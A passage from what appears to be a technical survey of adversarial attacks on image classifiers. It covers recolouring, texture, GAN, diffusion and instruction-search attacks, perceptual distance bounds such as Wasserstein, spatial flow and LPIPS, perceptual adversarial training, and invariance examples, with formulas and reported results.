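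*Natural Color Fool* (2022) recolours each region of an image using a library of realistic colour distributions built from a large collection of segmented scenes. It then refines the result using the gradient of a substitute model, whereas ColorFool's random trials use no gradient. The library can only make each region's colour plausible on its own, so the colours may still look strange together, as when a wall, a car and a coat are all the same red.

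### Borrowing texture

Bhattad and colleagues' other attack, tAdv, copies texture from a second image. It searches over the pixels themselves, as a norm-bounded attack does, and minimises

α · (difference in texture between x′ and s) + β · L(f(x′), t)

where x′ is the altered image and s is the source of the texture. To compare textures, the attack uses a separate network, VGG19, and records which of its features tend to occur together, without recording where. If a feature for stripes and a feature for orange often respond in the same places, that pair gets a high number, whether the tiger stands on the left or the right. Matching these numbers transfers a tiger's texture without its outline.

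Using a random image as s left obvious traces. The best results came from using the target-class image whose features in the network were most similar to the original's, because less then had to change. With α at 250, tAdv got 98.0% to 99.7% of images classified as the target class, depending on the network.

Nothing in this objective keeps the photograph realistic. If the attack runs for too long, the photograph starts to look like a painting, so Bhattad and colleagues stop the optimiser after 14 small steps. They set no norm bound, but stopping early still limits how much the pixel values can change.

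### Images made from scratch

Colour and texture attacks start from a photograph. Song, Kushman and colleagues instead generated new images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. In the version they used, the generator g(z, y) also takes a class label y, and an auxiliary classifier learns to recognise the class of each image.

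The attacker asks for an image of one class, say a 3, and searches the latent space, i.e. the possible values of z, for one that the target model reads as an 8. The loss has three parts:

- −log f(8 | g(z, 3)), which is small when the target model answers "8"
- the average over all coordinates of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), which penalises any coordinate that moves more than ε from a random starting point z⁰
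- −log c(3 | g(z, 3)), which is small when the auxiliary classifier c still answers "3"

The middle term resembles an ℓ∞ budget, except that it applies to z instead of the pixels and the attack can exceed it by incurring a penalty. It is there to keep the images varied, since without it every search for a 3 might end at the same image. The last term relies on the auxiliary classifier and the target model making different mistakes.

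To explain why such images exist, Song, Kushman and colleagues apply Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear models to the generator's input z instead of the pixels. They assume a perfect generator, whose images always belong to the requested class, but real generators sometimes produce images that don't.

The researchers paid five workers to label each image with a class or "N/A", and took the majority answer as the label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority matched the known label 99.6% of the time. The researchers used MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and faces labelled male or female (CelebA), partly because workers would have little doubt about the right labels.

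The results for three networks with adversarial training were:

| Images | PGD, small budget | GAN attack | GAN attack plus small noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column gives a sense of how well each network resists small perturbations, but it can't be compared fairly with the GAN attack's results, because any wrong answer counted as a success for PGD, while the GAN attack had to produce a particular one.

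Song, Kushman and colleagues also attacked two MNIST networks whose robustness had been certified. For perturbations of size up to 0.1, the proofs guarantee that no attack can succeed on more than 35.0% of training images for one network and 5.8% for the other. The GAN attack succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively. As the researchers point out, this does not break either defence, because the proofs cover small changes to existing images and the GAN attack generates new ones.

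For each certified network, the attack made 1,000 images per digit, all of which fooled the model by design. The 88.8% rate is the share that workers placed in the intended class, so it cannot be compared with robust accuracy, which is a share of ordinary test images. The rate also varied between digits. Only 57.3% of the intended 1s looked like 1s to the workers, compared with 95.7% of the 6s.

Images made for one network fooled others less often. The researchers took the MNIST images made against Mądry and colleagues' network, removed those that people had rejected, and tested the rest on five other networks. These images fooled the networks 4.9% to 22.9% of the time, or 15.1% to 37.0% with the added noise, which the researchers call moderate transfer. They trained their GAN only on digits and faces. Bhattad and colleagues note that GAN-based attacks usually fail to scale to ImageNet because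 GANs are unstable and take a lot of computation to train on complex images.

### How diffusion models make and edit images

Most recent attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, a program takes an image z₀ and mixes it with random noise r:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · r

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises, so at the last step, T, little is left except noise. A neural network learns to predict r from z_t. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image:

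estimate of z₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · predicted noise) / √ᾱ_t

Suppose one pixel has z₀ = 0.5, the noise is 1 and ᾱ_t is 0.64. Then z_t = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network predicts the noise perfectly, the estimate of z₀ is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5, the original value. If it predicts 0.9, the estimate is 0.575. To create an image, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before, and repeats until no noise is left.

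*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how attackers adapt this to an existing photograph. In a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, an encoder compresses the photograph into a smaller code, and a decoder turns the finished code back into pixels. The attack runs the denoising formula backwards, a process called inversion, to find the noise z_T from which the model would almost exactly regenerate the photograph. Changing z_T and denoising again gives a new version of the photograph.

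### DiffAttack and ACA: changing the latent

DiffAttack, from *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), turns a photograph into noise and then changes the latent with gradients. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of such attacks, it was the first to use a diffusion model to craft adversarial examples. Its objective has three aims:

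- raise the loss of a substitute classifier
- disturb the diffusion model's cross-attention, which links words such as "dog" to parts of the image
- preserve its self-attention, which links parts of the image to each other and so carries the layout

A diffusion model needs some ability to recognise a dog in order to draw one on request, so DiffAttack treats the model as a second classifier to fool. This is intended to make the resulting image also fool models the attacker has never seen. The self-attention term helps preserve the photograph's content, and so does limiting the inversion, which turns the photograph into noise. Early denoising steps determine an image's structure and late ones its details, so inverting the photograph only partway preserves more of it.

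ACA, which Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues also published in 2023, searches over z_T, the noise at the end of the full inversion. It raises the classifier's loss with gradient steps and a running total of past gradients, known as momentum. Jiang and colleagues reuse the method in their own attack, where each step is

m ← m + g/‖g‖₁, then z_T ← Π(z_T + μ · sign(m))

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z_T, m is the momentum and μ is the step size. The operation Π brings z_T back if it has moved too far from its starting point. This is projected gradient descent with momentum, applied to the noise instead of the pixels.

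Computing g exactly means tracing the effect of z_T through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. ACA instead computes the gradient with respect to the final code, just before the decoder, and multiplies it by a constant.

Some attacks that people call unrestricted still have a norm budget. Fazlija and colleagues count ACA as unrestricted because its budget applies to the latent z_T and does not cap the change to each pixel. Jiang and colleagues found that even slight changes to the latent can make the image drift from the original. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble their originals.

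Jiang and colleagues first fine-tune a small set of extra weights in the diffusion model on the photograph, until the model tends to reproduce the photograph even from altered noise. They start the attack only after this step because, they argue, optimizing for similarity and attack success together can increase success by reducing similarity.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, limit the change by splitting the latent into coarse and fine components with a wavelet transform and altering only the coarse ones, which carry overall shape and layout. They expect such changes to leave less visible grain and to fool more models, because different networks rely on the same broad structures. To save memory without skipping steps, their attack runs two linked copies of the latent through an exactly reversible version of the diffusion process, so it can recompute each intermediate state when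 needed instead of storing them all.

### AdvPP: replacing the distance with a distribution

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, show most directly what takes the place of the norm. Their attack, AdvPP, draws images at random with a probability proportional to a product:

p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) · p_dis(x′)

The "victim distribution" p_vic is high for images that the classifier assigns to the target class. The "distance distribution" p_dis is high for images close to the original. Here is an invented example, in which the original shows a hamster, the target is "teapot", and only three images are possible:

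| Image | p_dis | p_vic | Product | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost exact copy | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.0075 | 13% |
| Same hamster, different fur and background | 0.249 | 0.20 | 0.0498 | 86% |
| Teapot | 0.001 | 0.79 | 0.0008 | 1% |

The ordinary norm-minimising attack is a special case. Suppose p_dis is proportional to exp(−c₁‖x′ − x‖₂²), a bell curve centred on the original, and p_vic is proportional to exp(−c₂ · loss). The most probable image then minimises c₁‖x′ − x‖₂² + c₂ · loss, the weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. Using an ℓ2 penalty therefore means assuming that images closer to the original in ℓ2 distance are more likely to keep its meaning. Zhang and colleagues think a generative model can better identify which images keep it.

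For ImageNet, AdvPP fine-tunes a diffusion model on the one photograph under attack, so that it generates variations of that photograph, and uses it as p_dis. At each denoising step, AdvPP estimates the clean image, computes the gradient that would raise the classifier's score for the target class, and moves the result slightly in that direction. A constant c sets the strength of this adjustment. The attack sets no hard limit on how much the image can change, but it is unlikely to produce an image that the fine-tuned model would rarely generate.

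In a test on 1,000 photographs without people, AdvPP fooled ResNet-50 84.5% of the time with c = 5, 88.4% with c = 10 and 91.3% with c = 20. In the same test, Natural Color Fool reached 94.2%, cAdv 93.3% and ColorFool 90.4%. These rates are based only on the model's answer. A second version of AdvPP, for MNIST, learns p_dis from shifted, rotated and warped copies of a digit. It succeeded 100% of the time against an adversarially trained network, but only because the procedure discards samples that fail to fool the network and draws new ones.

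The main drawback is the need to fine-tune a model for every photograph. *AdvDiff* (2023) avoids this by steering an existing diffusion model without retraining it. But like the GAN attack, it generates images from a class label instead of editing a particular photograph.

### Adversarial Scenario Attack: searching over instructions

Editing software can now change a photograph according to written instructions, so an attacker can search for instructions that produce an adversarial image. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) introduces Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), which needs no gradients and no substitute model. The attacker sees only the target model's confidence in each class and may query the model at most 100 times per image.

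The search variable is an instruction p, such as "put the dog on a snowy field". An image editor, FLUX.2, carries it out and returns an edited image x_p. The objective is to raise the score

J(p) = (highest confidence in any wrong class) − (confidence in the correct class)

The model's answer is wrong once J(p) is above zero. Each round has four stages:

1. A language model, Gemma 4, looks at the photograph and the results so far and writes three instructions: one for the background, one for weather and atmosphere, and one for material or colour.
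2. The editor renders all three, and the attack scores each with one query.
3. The attack joins the best instruction to the others with "and", one at a time, and keeps each addition only if it raises the score.
4. If no edit has succeeded, the language model gets the scores and writes new instructions that refine the best one and avoid what the others had in common.

Suppose a snowy background scores −0.20, fog −0.35 and a wet coat −0.50. The attack then tries "snowy background and fog". If this combination scores +0.05, the model has misclassified the image after four queries.

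When an edit fools the classifier, Gemma 4 compares the edited image with the original. It checks whether the main subject is the same, whether the edit matches the instruction, and whether anything else has changed. If it rejects the image, it writes a sentence explaining the problem, and the search continues.

Song, Go and Jung tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against eight models and compared it with four earlier query-based attacks:

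| Model | ASA success | Average queries when successful | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | 23.9% |
| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 | 26.6% |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 | 32.1% |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.9% | 7.8 | 44.3% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 6.1 | 52.8% |

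The comparison favours ASA because it can replace the entire background, while most earlier attacks of this kind must stay within a norm bound. The results are better evidence of how little computing time an unrestricted attack now needs. ASA took 26 seconds per image on a high-end chip and needed no preparation, whereas the strongest earlier attack first needed about 19 hours of training. But ASA depends on an editor and a language model that other organisations had already trained.

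The check on the edited images is weaker than the success rates suggest, because the same language model proposes each edit and judges whether the object survived it. The paper's main text reports no human study. Song, Go and Jung support their claim of naturalness with automatic scores for similarity and image quality. Changing the background usually leaves the label correct, but changing the material may not. Some people would call a dog with a bronze coat a statue, for example. The researchers did guard against instructions that add an object from another ImageNet class, which made up 0.9% to 6.5% of instructions. They counted an attack as a failure if the model output the class named in the instruction.

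They also ran four of the older attacks on three of the same models:

| Attack | Swin | ConvNeXt | Vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 60.6% | 49.8% | 69.4% |
| Natural Color Fool | 83.6% | 66.2% | 77.7% |
| ACA | 80.8% | 80.4% | 84.5% |
| DiffAttack | 89.8% | 97.6% | 88.9% |
| ASA | 89.3% | 87.2% | 90.9% |

ColorFool had reached 90.4% against ResNet-50 in Zhang and colleagues' test, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the name of the model. DiffAttack did best on two of the three models, but it used their gradients, whereas ASA came close with only a few queries.

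Some of ASA's instructions also worked on other photographs. Song, Go and Jung applied the instructions they had found against ConvNeXt, unchanged, to 50 new photographs from each of 430 classes, and ResNet-50 misclassified 50.1% of the results. That figure includes photographs that ResNet-50 might have misclassified anyway, and Bhattad and colleagues give its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet as 76.15%. The rate was 33.8% with instructions from a simplified version of ASA that lacked the three categories, the feedback and the combining step. The 16-point gap may overstate how much better the full version's instructions are, because a class for which the attack found no instruction counts as zero.

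## The case for keeping a bound but measuring distance differently

Without a norm bound, evaluators have no automatic way to tell whether an altered image's original label is still correct. Some researchers would therefore keep a bound, so that the attacker has to stay near a given original, but replace the ℓp norm with a distance based on how different the two images look to people or on how much the original has been warped.

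*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) describes the ideal bound. Let d*(x, x′) be how different images x and x′ look to people. The attacker may submit any x′ for which d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*, where ε* is the threshold below which people cannot tell the two apart. This allows much less than Brown and colleagues' contest, which accepted any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle. A bright sticker on a bicycle doesn't change the correct label, but people can see it, so it falls outside the perceptual bound. Nobody can compute d* exactly, so the proposals use different substitutes.

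### Testing ℓp norms on people

An ℓp bound can exclude changes that people hardly notice, such as the one-pixel shift of a striped image. It can also include changes that alter what people see, and Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) looked for examples of these in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*.

They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images. Each participant saw only one kind of image, so nobody could compare an altered image with its original. Some saw unaltered images and others ordinary attacks on Mądry and colleagues' networks. The rest saw images the researchers had altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well as the network. For ℓ0, a member of the team made these by hand in a photo editor, changing an average of about 35 of a digit's 784 pixels. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, an algorithm made them by lowering the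 image's structural similarity (SSIM) to the original. SSIM is an older formula for visual similarity, with a maximum of 1.

The table shows how often participants gave the correct label:

| Norm | Images | Size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
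| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ℓ0 result is the strongest evidence against the norm. The changes were about as large as those in earlier attacks, and participants who mislabelled the digits were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals. The CIFAR-10 results are less relevant to current practice, because the ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the RobustBench budget and the ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times the budget of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller budgets might not mislead anyone. They also point out that a correct label does not prove a change invisible, since people may recognise a dog and still notice something wrong with the picture.

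Replacing the norm with SSIM would not have solved the problem. Two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, while a picture and a noisy copy of itself had 0.77.

### The cost of moving brightness

An ℓp norm compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, takes account of how far apart pixels are. It treats brightness as a material, or "mass", and measures the least work that would rearrange one image into the other. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed it as a bound on attackers. For images x and z, each scaled so that its mass adds up to 1, the distance is

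the minimum over Π of the sum of Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ over all pairs of pixels

Πᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels. The plan Π has to use up all the mass in x and produce exactly z.

Take a row of six pixels, three white and then three black:

| Change to (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | ℓ∞ | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel: (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
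| Turn everything grey: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Shifting the row moves all the mass one pixel, a Wasserstein distance of 1. Turning the row grey moves half the mass three pixels, a distance of 1.5. The Wasserstein distance therefore ranks the shift as the smaller change, as a person would, while ℓ∞ ranks it as the larger. But the Wasserstein ranking reverses if the white and black pixels alternate. The distance for the shift is still 1, but the distance for turning the row grey is only 0.5, because half the mass moves to the adjacent pixel. So the Wasserstein distance gives the wrong ranking for fine stripes, the pattern on which ℓp norms do so badly.

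The attack is projected gradient descent with a Wasserstein budget. After each step, the program has to bring the image back within the budget. This is a large optimisation problem, because a plan for moving mass between pixels in one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has over a million entries (1,024 × 1,024). Wong and colleagues solved it approximately and let mass move only within a 5 × 5 square. At a radius of 0.1, equivalent to moving 10% of the mass by one pixel, the attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack to 76%.

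That 76% did not mean much, because the attack was weak. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) tested the approximate method on random data with a budget of 0.5. It should have returned points at a distance of exactly 0.5, but they lay between 0.267 and 0.437, so the attack was not using its full budget. Its exact method cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of only 0.005, where the older attack had left it at 65.6%.

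Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, also found a flaw in the definition. It scales every image to the same total mass, so uniformly dimming an image adds no Wasserstein distance. When they divided every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30, the network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of them. Hu and colleagues fixed this by requiring the total brightness to stay the same. They also improved the attack's gradient steps. At one radius, Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence was 82% accurate under the old attack and 20% accurate under the new one.

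The Wasserstein distance also lacks one of the main advantages of ℓp norms, the ease of proving robustness. Many proof methods start from the range of values each pixel can take and work out the resulting range in each layer of the network. A small Wasserstein budget is enough to move all of a pixel's mass to its neighbours, or to move mass from them to it, so every pixel can take any value from the minimum to the maximum. Wong and colleagues concluded that these methods could prove nothing useful about Wasserstein attacks.

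### Bending the image

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduces stAdv, an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their colours directly. It gives each pixel of the new image a flow vector (Δu, Δv) that points to the place in the original where the pixel gets its value. If that place lies between pixels, the attack takes a weighted average of the nearest four. For example, a point a quarter of the way from a pixel of 0.2 to a neighbour of 0.6 has the value 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. This average changes smoothly with the flow, so the attack can use gradients to search for a suitable flow.

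The attack minimises

L_adv + τ · L_flow

L_adv is Carlini and Wagner's loss for a targeted attack, and τ sets the weight of the second term. L_flow adds up, over all pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q,

√((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²)

If every pixel moves by the same amount, all these differences are zero. The attack can therefore slide the whole image sideways without increasing the measured distance, which grows only when the attack stretches or tears the image.

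Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people an altered image next to its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose the altered image in 47.0% of 2,740 trials, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. On a CIFAR-10 network with PGD adversarial training, stAdv succeeded 49.2% of the time and the Carlini-Wagner attack 21.4%. The two attacks had no common limit on how much they could change an image, so this does not show that the network is weaker against bending than against equally visible pixel changes.

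L_flow is a penalty, so a strong enough L_adv term can outweigh it. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) replaces it with a hard limit on the size of the flow. In that paper's experiments, the flow tended to rearrange pixels within small regions and leave the overall shapes in place, whatever the value of τ, which casts doubt on the idea that the attack gently bends objects.

### Comparing a network's activations

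Laidlaw and colleagues wanted one distance to cover many kinds of change. They used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and four co-authors published in 2018. It passes two images through an image classifier and compares their activations, the numbers that each layer computes.

Each layer produces a list of numbers for every position in a grid laid over the image. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins the results from all layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

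d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Suppose a network has one layer with two positions and two numbers at each. The first image gives (3, 4) and (0, 2), which scale to (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The second gives (6, 8) and (2, 0), which scale to (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). At the first position, the numbers doubled but kept the same pattern, so this position adds nothing to the distance. At the second, the pattern changed completely, and the distance is √2/√2 = 1.

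Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs of images to test how well LPIPS matches human vision. People saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image, and said whether the two were the same. The pairs came from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with the AlexNet classifier, correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. Even LPIPS computed with a network of random weights did better than ℓ2. But these results are averages over whole attacks, and a distance that ranks attacks well can still misjudge many individual images.

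The strongest of their attacks, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), maximises

margin − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The margin is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The penalty is zero within the budget ε and grows steadily outside it. As in the Carlini-Wagner attack, the program adjusts the weight λ to find a successful image within the budget.

### Training against the perceptual attack

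Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses Mądry and colleagues' formula with an LPIPS budget in place of the norm bound. Its training attack is a faster version of LPA that uses a fixed schedule for λ and may slightly exceed the budget. The distance can be computed with a separate network or with the classifier being trained.

On 100 ImageNet classes, a network with ordinary training classified 89.1% of clean images correctly, but 2.4% under a recolouring attack and 0.0% under every other attack. The next table gives the accuracy of networks with adversarial training. The "all five" column counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under all five attacks in the preceding columns. Laidlaw and colleagues used their human study to set attack budgets at which the attacks were about equally visible.

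| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | stAdv | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, same network | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT had not trained on any of the five attacks, yet its score against all of them together was more than two and a half times that of the next best model. Nearly all of its gain over ℓ2 training came from the bending and recolouring attacks, and the ℓ2 model was slightly better against the other three. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that equally visible attacks have similar LPIPS distances but very different ℓp norms, so an ℓp budget large enough to cover them all would ruin training.

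On CIFAR-10, PAT withstood all the test attacks on 21.9% of images, compared with 21.4% for a model trained on those attacks, and it took a quarter of the training time. A version of PAT that measured distance with AlexNet reached 27.8%, but its clean accuracy was 71.6%, down from 94.8% with ordinary training.

PAT is meant to protect a model against every change within an LPIPS budget, but the last column of the table shows that accuracy fell to 2.4% under LPA, which searches that same budget. The best CIFAR-10 model kept 9.8%. PAT therefore made models more robust to several familiar attacks but did not make them robust by its own definition.

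### Why no distance can match human labels without solving the task

Tramèr and colleagues object to every distance of this kind. They call a distance "aligned" with human judgement if every image is closer to all images that share its true label than to any image that doesn't. Their Lemma 4 states that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

The argument uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest stored example. If the classifier stores one picture for each class, say one cat, one dog and one ship, alignment guarantees that a new photograph of a cat is closer to the stored cat than to the dog or the ship, so the classifier labels it "cat". The same holds for every image and every class, so the classifier never makes a mistake. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance that is 0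 when two images get the same label and 1 otherwise.

Researchers want the distance to build a classifier that agrees with people even under attack, but an aligned distance would already give them that classifier. With any other distance, some images have no right budget, because a small budget leaves out some images that keep the label and a larger one lets in images that change it. Tramèr and colleagues later demonstrated this on handwritten digits.

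Alignment is a very strong requirement, however, because a photograph of a sleeping black cat must be closer to a drawing of a ginger cat than to any picture of a dog. The perceptual bound only has to identify images that look the same, which people can judge without knowing what the images show. The lemma therefore does not rule out a good measure of how visible a change is, although it does rule out a perfect distance for Brown and colleagues' contest, where any picture of the right object counts.

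An imperfect distance can still be useful if it improves on ℓp norms. LPIPS followed human judgements more closely than ℓ2 did, and training with it protected models against attacks that ℓp training handled badly. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) asks people to judge similarity during the search instead of using a formula. Its experiments needed only a few rounds per example, but adversarial training needs millions of altered images.

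### Attacks on the distance itself

A learned distance may match human judgement better than an ℓp norm on average, but that offers little protection, because an optimiser working within the learned distance will look for places where it is wrong. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) cites several demonstrations of such attacks and concludes that all neural perceptual distances are vulnerable to them. An ℓp norm is a cruder measure, but it has no learned weights for an attacker to exploit.

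One response is to try to make the distance itself resist adversarial attack. *R-LPIPS* (2023) does this with LPIPS and uses the new distance to retest PAT models. The models had some resistance to attacks within an LPIPS budget but were "highly vulnerable" to attacks within an R-LPIPS budget. The protection that PAT gives thus depends on which network measures the distance. Some of the drop may occur because a budget of the same size can allow a more visible change under one distance than under another.

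Muthukumar and colleagues do without a perceptual network. Their measure, Projected Displacement, is based on "unsafe" directions, along which a large enough change alters the true label. For a perturbation δ of an image x, it is

the maximum over unsafe directions u of max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u)

where g(x, u) is how far x can move in direction u before its label changes. Suppose the label changes after a distance of 10. A perturbation that moves the image 5 units in that direction scores 0.5 for it, while one at right angles to it scores 0 however large it is. Heavy noise, motion blur and a change in saturation can therefore all get low scores, even at an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. The set of perturbations below a given score also has a simple shape, which allowed Muthukumar and colleagues to adapt AutoAttack to it. They found the measure about as good as DreamSim, a leading learned distance, at separating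 changes that keep the label from those that alter it.

Computing the exact formula requires knowing where the true label changes, which is the problem Lemma 4 describes. The practical version instead estimates the unsafe directions from training images of other classes. It is easy to compute for any labelled dataset, but it could give a low score to a change that alters the label in a way unlike any of those images.

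Other recent work uses learned distances alongside ℓp norms. *DASH* (2025) blends the outputs of several ℓp attacks in stages, with weights chosen to cause an error while keeping perceptual distortion low. Shirian and colleagues capped how much ℓ1 attacks on an ImageNet network could change any single value, and the median LPIPS distance fell by 68% for one attack and 38% for another. They present this as lower measured distortion, not as evidence that people would fail to notice the change.

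## Does a small norm keep the true label unchanged?

Evaluators who keep the original label for an attacked image assume that no perturbation within the budget changes how people label it. They can test this assumption by searching for small perturbations that do. If people give the altered image a new label but the model keeps its old answer, the altered image is an invariance example.

### Invariance examples and the trade-off

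Tramèr and colleagues define these with the function O, which returns the true label. Take an image x that the model f classifies correctly. An altered image x* is an invariance example within the budget ε if it meets three conditions:

- f(x*) = f(x)
- O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is a valid class, not "garbage"
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Here the perturbation changes the true label but not the model's answer, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. A standard benchmark would mark the answer correct because it matches the original label.

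Whether such examples can exist depends on the distance from x to the nearest image of another true class:

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which O(x + δ) is a valid class other than O(x)

If the budget exceeds ε*(x), a perfectly robust model must get that nearest image wrong. In one example from the paper, changing only 20 of 784 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Suppose that 20 is the minimum for this digit, and that shifting the 3 slightly to one side changes 60 pixels. A model perfectly robust at an ℓ0 budget of 25 has to answer "3" for every image within 25 pixels, including the 5. A budget of 15 avoids this error but does not cover the shifted 3, so a model perfectly robust at 15 may still misread it. No ℓ0 budget covers the shifted 3 without also covering the 5. A better distance than ℓ0 would reduce such conflicts, but by Lemma 4, finding one that eliminates them is as hard as building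 a perfect classifier.

### From unlimited changes to bounded ones

The idea started without a norm bound. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that loses no information, so running it backwards recovers the input image exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 of its output numbers are class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The new image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first.

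The network showed this effect even though it classified ImageNet images about as well as VGG19, a common design (29.5% error versus 28.7%). A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that cannot be run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the effect partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which trains a network to find enough clues to predict the label but does not train it to use all of them.

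Without a bound, an invariance example can be trivial if only the final answer matters. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker who starts from an 8 could submit any ordinary digit that the model already mistakes for an 8.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) added the bound and asked what robustness training does to a model. Their extreme case is a model that gives the same answer to every input. No perturbation can change its answer, but the model is useless.

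A less extreme case is a classifier that must tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It computes a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates, and it still classifies nearly 100% of ordinary test points correctly. If a point on the inner sphere has zeros in all ten ignored coordinates, an attacker can raise one of them to √(1.3² − 1²) ≈ 0.83. This moves the point to the outer sphere, but the classifier still computes a distance of 1 and labels it "inner". Ordinary attacks fail on inner-sphere points, so a test that used only those attacks would miss this fault.

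### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance examples on MNIST because it was the only image collection on which models had become strongly robust to norm-bounded attacks. Their ℓ0 attack works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
2. Make copies of these that are rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. These changes should not affect the label.
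3. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose it is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
5. Apply each possible combination of clusters to the 8, and use a generative model to pick the result that looks most like a real 3.

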